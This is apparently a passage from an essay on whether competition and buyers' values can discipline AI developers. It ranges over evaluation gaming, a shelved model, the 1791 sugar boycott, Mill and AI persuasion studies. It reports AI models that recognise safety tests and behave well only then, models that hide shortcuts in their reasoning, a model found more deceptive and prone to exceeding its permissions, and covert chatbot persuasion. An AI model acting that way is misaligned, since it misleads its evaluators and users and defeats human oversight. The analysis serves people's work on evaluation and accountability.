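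An evaluator who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a great improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. That policy keeps the evidence useful, but customers have to trust each developer to follow it. A developer that broke the policy, even by mistake, would have more reassuring results to publish than one that followed it. Google's account of its own mistake is therefore useful, since few outsiders could have discovered it.

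Models may also detect that they are being tested, as the newer Claude models often did in the AI Security Institute's scenarios. OpenAI has said that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline credited to The Decoder on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page.

A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion m of real tasks, recognizes a proportion q of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Then

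measured rate of misbehavior = m × (1 − q)

Two models might both misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks but behave well whenever they recognize a test. If the older one recognizes half of all tests and the newer one recognizes 90 per cent, the older will misbehave in 5 per cent of tests and the newer in 1 per cent. A buyer would see a fivefold improvement where there was none. A buyer could also make the opposite mistake and distrust an accurate score, because a model might recognize most tests and still behave just as well when nobody is testing it.

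After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, regulators looked for software that detected tests. Evaluators of AI can do something similar by making tests more realistic, checking whether a model's reasoning mentions a test, and comparing test results with records of ordinary use. Developers and large deployers hold most of those records. An independent rating that drew on them would be much harder to game than one based on published questions, but users would have to accept that an auditor might read their conversations.

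### The model that OpenAI shelved

Despite these weaknesses, tests have kept at least one major product off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do (cited in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

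No buyer had to detect the deception, tell anyone about it or switch to a rival. The tests also revealed the problem before the model could harm customers, who can use exit or voice only after a product is on sale. Like Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, the decision was more credible than a promise because of how much the company gave up to make it.

Competition may still have influenced the decision. A company that pays for an AI agent doesn't want it to exceed its permissions, and after the Hugging Face break-in another incident could have been very expensive for OpenAI. OpenAI's commercial interests and safety standards therefore favoured much the same decision. A model that subtly favoured OpenAI's products would be a harder test of those standards, because releasing it might be profitable and customers probably wouldn't notice.

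OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Its developers may have corrected the faults that the tests had found, or they may have trained the new model on cases too similar to those tests, or the model may have become better at recognizing the tests. All three would produce a passing score, so a customer who saw only the score could not tell which had happened. An outside auditor with scenarios that OpenAI had never seen would have a better chance of finding out.

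## What if the people who choose have the wrong values?

If a perfect audit told buyers exactly how each AI system behaves, they would reward the behavior they want, whether or not it is good. Suppose a landlord wants to keep families of a certain religion out of her building. One AI screening assistant treats all applicants alike, and another finds plausible excuses for turning those families away. Without reliable information, she might buy the fair one by mistake, but an accurate audit would help her choose the one that discriminates.

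The earlier model of five suppliers has the same limit, because it measures values by the choosers' own standards. Let ρ be the correlation between those standards and the right ones. If nothing else in the choosers' scores is related to the right standards, then

winner's expected values by the right standards = ρ × winner's expected values by the choosers' standards

Choosers who saw everything and cared equally about values and performance got a winner 0.82 standard deviations above average by their own standards. If ρ is 0.5, that winner is 0.41 above average by the right standards. If ρ is −0.3, it is 0.25 below average, whereas choosers who could barely see values would get a winner 0.03 below average, because they would choose almost entirely on performance. Disclosure, concern about values and extra rivals all make the winner better by the choosers' standards, so they make things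 worse when choosers approve of the wrong things.

The people who choose may be mistaken about what is right, or they may ignore people or animals who can neither buy nor vote. The product may also have changed what they approve of. British buyers of slave-grown sugar were mistaken about slavery and ignored the people it harmed, until campaigners changed many of their minds.

### The boycott of slave-grown sugar

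For generations, British households bought sugar that enslaved people grew in the West Indies. The market worked well by the buyers' standards, since planters who produced sugar more cheaply could sell more of it. The enslaved workers could not take their labour elsewhere and had no vote in the Parliament that allowed the trade.

In April 1791, the House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade. Later that year, a London bookseller named William Fox published a pamphlet urging people to give up West Indian sugar and rum. Rendell's *slave sugar and the boycott of 1791* reports that it ran to 25 editions and sold 70,000 copies. Fox described slave dealers, holders and drivers as "virtually agents of the consumer", meaning that people who bought sugar were in effect employing them. Readers who already knew about slavery could now see themselves as responsible for it.

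Nobody counted the boycotters, and estimates of their number differ widely. Gleadle and Hanley, in *Children Against Slavery*, report that the campaigner Thomas Clarkson claimed some 300,000 families had joined by the end of 1791, and that the historian Seymour Drescher called this "not an unreasonable guess". But Clarkson's own history of the campaign, published in 1808, says 300,000 persons. Britain had about ten million people, so 300,000 persons would be 3 per cent of the population, while 300,000 families of five would be 15 per cent. In 1792 the writer Maria Edgeworth put the figure for England at only 25,000 people. Local reports don't show which estimate is right. American newspapers that year carried claims of 12,000 abstainers in Limerick and 300 families in Worcester, according to *Striking at the Root of Corruption*.

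According to Rendell, grocers reported that demand had fallen by a third. But prices rose after enslaved people revolted in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that was then the world's largest sugar producer, so some households may have cut back to save money.

Fox calculated that 38,000 families, each giving up five pounds of sugar a week and a matching amount of rum, could end the slave trade to Britain's islands. Clarkson's 300,000 families were nearly eight times that number, yet the trade continued until 1807. Most families used far less than five pounds a week. Planters could also sell to other countries what British households refused, especially while Saint-Domingue's customers were short of sugar.

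The boycott probably mattered more as politics than as economic pressure. According to Gleadle and Hanley, historians see it as an inclusive form of activism, based in the home, in which women took a leading part. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections, but they could decide whether their households used sugar. In 1792, campaigners sent Parliament more than 500 petitions, and the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled the plan.

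Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, after a second, larger boycott in the 1820s and a major slave revolt in Jamaica. Historians disagree about why Britain acted. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery had become less useful to British capitalism, while Drescher argued that Britain gave up a trade that was still valuable. Neither explanation makes the boycott of 1791 decisive. The 1833 law compensated slaveholders but not the people they had enslaved, so even the Parliament that ended slavery partly accepted the slaveholders' claims.

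### Mill's answer

The boycott supports fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be mistaken, so we need ways to find our mistakes. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people can correct their errors through experience and discussion, and that they need discussion to interpret experience. British buyers had generations of experience with sugar before Fox persuaded many of them to think about it differently.

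Mill gave several reasons for letting people attack accepted opinions. The critics may be right, and anyone who silences them assumes she can't be wrong. They may be partly right and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if they are entirely wrong, people who never have to answer them will forget the reasons for their own beliefs, and eventually what those beliefs mean.

On this view, competition can work even when the people who choose have the wrong values, as long as it leaves room for a minority who think everyone else is wrong. Fox could print his pamphlet although the Commons had just voted the other way, and households could try going without sugar before most of their neighbours agreed with them. Mill called such trials "experiments in living", and thought that people could judge a way of life better once somebody had tried it. Rival AI developers can run similar experiments.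 When one refuses a contract on principle, others can see what it loses by refusing.

Anyone who distrusts the values of buyers and voters also has to say whose values should replace theirs. A regulator or a company's board can be as wrong as the public, and harder to correct. Popper made a similar argument about rulers.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed Mill's idea in a 2014 lecture on British abolition, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*. She argued that power distorts the moral judgement of those who hold it, so argument alone seldom moves them. Petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people forced Britons to take objections to slavery seriously, and emancipation then tested the slaveholders' predictions about what freed people would do. In her account, correcting wrong values depends on organized pressure as well as free speech.

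### When criticism fails

Mill called the belief that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and observed that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. He thought truth's advantage was that people can keep rediscovering it after others suppress it, until it appears at a time when it can survive, though that could take centuries.

Economic theory does not guarantee that competition will penalize wrong values, either. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), Alvin Goldman and James Cox argued that competitive markets are good at giving consumers what they want, which may not be the truth. If readers prefer comforting beliefs, competition will produce more of them. The users who rated flattering chatbots as more trustworthy had this kind of preference.

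Eugenics shows how a bad idea can win an open debate. Critics such as the writer G. K. Chesterton attacked it in print, but it still won over many scientists, reformers and legislators. In a 1919 dissent, the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is an idea's power to win acceptance in the competition of the market. Eight years later, he wrote the ruling that let Virginia sterilize a young woman, Carrie Buck, against her will. American states sterilized some 60,000 people under eugenics laws.

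A fallibilist can reply that eugenics eventually lost much of its support, and that a country that had silenced its critics might have kept it longer. This is a good reason to protect criticism, but today's choosers may still have the wrong values. Correction may also come too late to prevent irreversible harm, as it did for many people enslaved during the forty-two years between Fox's pamphlet and the law that ended slavery.

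Criticism also works only if its audience can still be persuaded. A tea drinker who agreed with Fox only had to give up sugar, but a planter who agreed stood to lose his fortune. Voters who excused undemocratic conduct by their own party faced a similar choice. When people have a lot to lose by changing their minds, they may respond to more criticism only by finding better excuses.

### What "wrong" adds to "rejected"

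Philosophers disagree about what makes standards right, and the disagreement affects how much anyone can expect from open discussion.

A moral realist holds that slavery would have been wrong even if everybody had reflected carefully and still approved of it. On this view, even the best possible discussion might end in error, so a realist who trusts competition needs a further reason to think that reflection leads people towards the moral facts.

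For many constructivists, what is wrong depends on what people would reject under suitable conditions, such as knowing the facts and reasoning consistently, so better reflection brings people closer to the right answer by definition. But a plantation owner might know all the facts, reason consistently and still care only about his profits. A constructivist must either accept that he makes no moral mistake or add concern for other people to the conditions.

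According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. That person doesn't have to be a buyer. An enslaved person could reasonably reject any principle that allowed slavery, so on this view slavery is wrong even if all the buyers approve of it.

An expressivist thinks that calling slavery wrong expresses opposition to it rather than describing a moral fact. She can consistently oppose slavery even if everyone else in her society approves of it. A simple relativist, who equates "wrong" with "rejected by one's own society", has more trouble with the sugar boycott. On that view, the early critics of slavery were mistaken until enough people agreed with them, and then became right. All of these views except simple relativism allow that nearly everyone in a market could be wrong at once.

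### Those with no purchase or vote

Sometimes the people choosing know that a harm is wrong but give it too little weight because it falls on someone else. In the Swiss laboratory markets, a buyer who gave a stranger's loss even a tenth as much weight as her own would have bought the harmless product, but the harmful one made up more than half of purchases.

People outside a market can sometimes make themselves heard. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an autobiography in 1789 that British readers bought in large numbers, and people still in slavery revolted. But animals and people who haven't been born can't testify.

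Suppose an AI system that runs henhouses learns that it can cut the cost of eggs by crowding the hens almost to the point where they begin to die. The farmer's profits rise, shoppers pay less and the developer wins more contracts. Everyone who buys or votes is satisfied, so the developer hears no complaints unless somebody objects on the hens' behalf.

A law could set a minimum amount of space for each hen, but the legislators who would pass it answer to voters who buy eggs. The hens' protection therefore depends on whether enough people care about them and whether campaigners can persuade the rest.

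### When the product changes its judges

Fox was independent of the sugar planters whose product his readers were judging. Unlike sugar, AI systems talk with the people who judge them, including about politics and morals. If those conversations change what users approve of, a system can gain approval without behaving any better.

For example, suppose a user places her own view of privacy and an assistant's conduct on a five-point scale, and complains when the two are more than one point apart. The two start 1.4 points apart. If conversations with the assistant move her view half a point towards its conduct, the gap falls to 0.9 and she stops complaining. The developer sees one fewer complaint, just as it would if it had fixed the problem.

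Several experiments have measured how much AI systems can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue with British adults about political issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the shift in the American experiment was larger than the average effect of political advertising.

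Two other studies tested whether chatbots can change people's moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was high and for strictness if it was low.

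| Experiment | What changed | Shift right afterwards | Shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a political statement, 100-point scale | About 9 to 12 points for leading models | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US | Preference between candidates, 100-point scale | 2 to 3 points | About a third after more than a month |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rule-based leaning, gap between groups | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 after two weeks |
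| Lyu and colleagues | Consequence-based leaning, gap between groups | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, leniency | Rated immorality, nine-point scale | −0.50 points | −0.67 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, strictness | Rated immorality, nine-point scale | +1.25 points | +1.48 after two weeks |

The evidence that these effects last is weaker than it appears in the table. Lin and colleagues got their figure of a third by tracking how much of each person's change remained. When they compared the groups directly at follow-up, most differences were not statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues used the same 20 dilemmas throughout, so participants may have remembered arguments about those cases. In a second experiment, though, the shifts did carry over to opinions on social policies.

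A different problem with Teng and colleagues' design is that people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody argues with them. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled this out as the explanation for their results, but the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness.

It is also unclear how much more persuasive conversation is than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for conversation or tailored messages over a single generic message.

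These results are partly good news for Mill, whose argument depends on people being able to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In Canada, support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after a chatbot argued for him with facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was told not to use them.

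But the chatbots could persuade people to favor either candidate, rules or consequences, and strictness or leniency. People responded to claims that sounded like evidence, and the methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People who are open to persuasion can have their wrong values corrected, but whoever instructs the chatbot chooses which views it argues for.

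### Persuasion in everyday use

Most of these participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Velez and colleagues built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for their own purposes over four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Some of the others had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

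The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1, which could easily be chance.

The hidden campaign had few chances to persuade people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, and 40 per cent of the targeted participants never saw a mention. Among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, which suggests that a passing remark persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

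Users also rated the persuasive version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this could therefore lose users to competitors, although the participants did not trust the chatbot less or send it significantly fewer messages. They were paid to use it, so the experiment could not show how many would have left.

A chatbot may have more influence when users raise the subject themselves. Few conversations are about basic income, but many people ask for advice about quarrels, where the assistant's moral judgement is part of the answer. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a single flattering conversation about such a quarrel made people noticeably more certain that they were right.

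Influence can also be harder to notice when the AI is helping with something else. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty. Biased AI writing suggestions moved their opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift in their opinions.

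Small shifts in people's judgment matter more when they all go in the same direction. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 52 per cent chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If a popular AI system lowers each person's chance by one percentage point, the majority will be right only 74 per cent of the time, and if it lowers each person's chance by four points, only 10 per cent. Real voters are not independent, but the example shows why many separate mistakes do less damage than an influence that shifts everyone the same way.

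The slants of rival AI systems would partly cancel out, but not if users choose the system that already agrees with them and become more certain of their views.

Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that outsiders can see little of how the major providers choose a chatbot's settings or how often they change them. Even a careful auditor might miss a slant she had come to share after years of using the same system. Researchers could look for such drift by tracking the opinions of people who rarely use AI as a comparison, while there are still enough of them.
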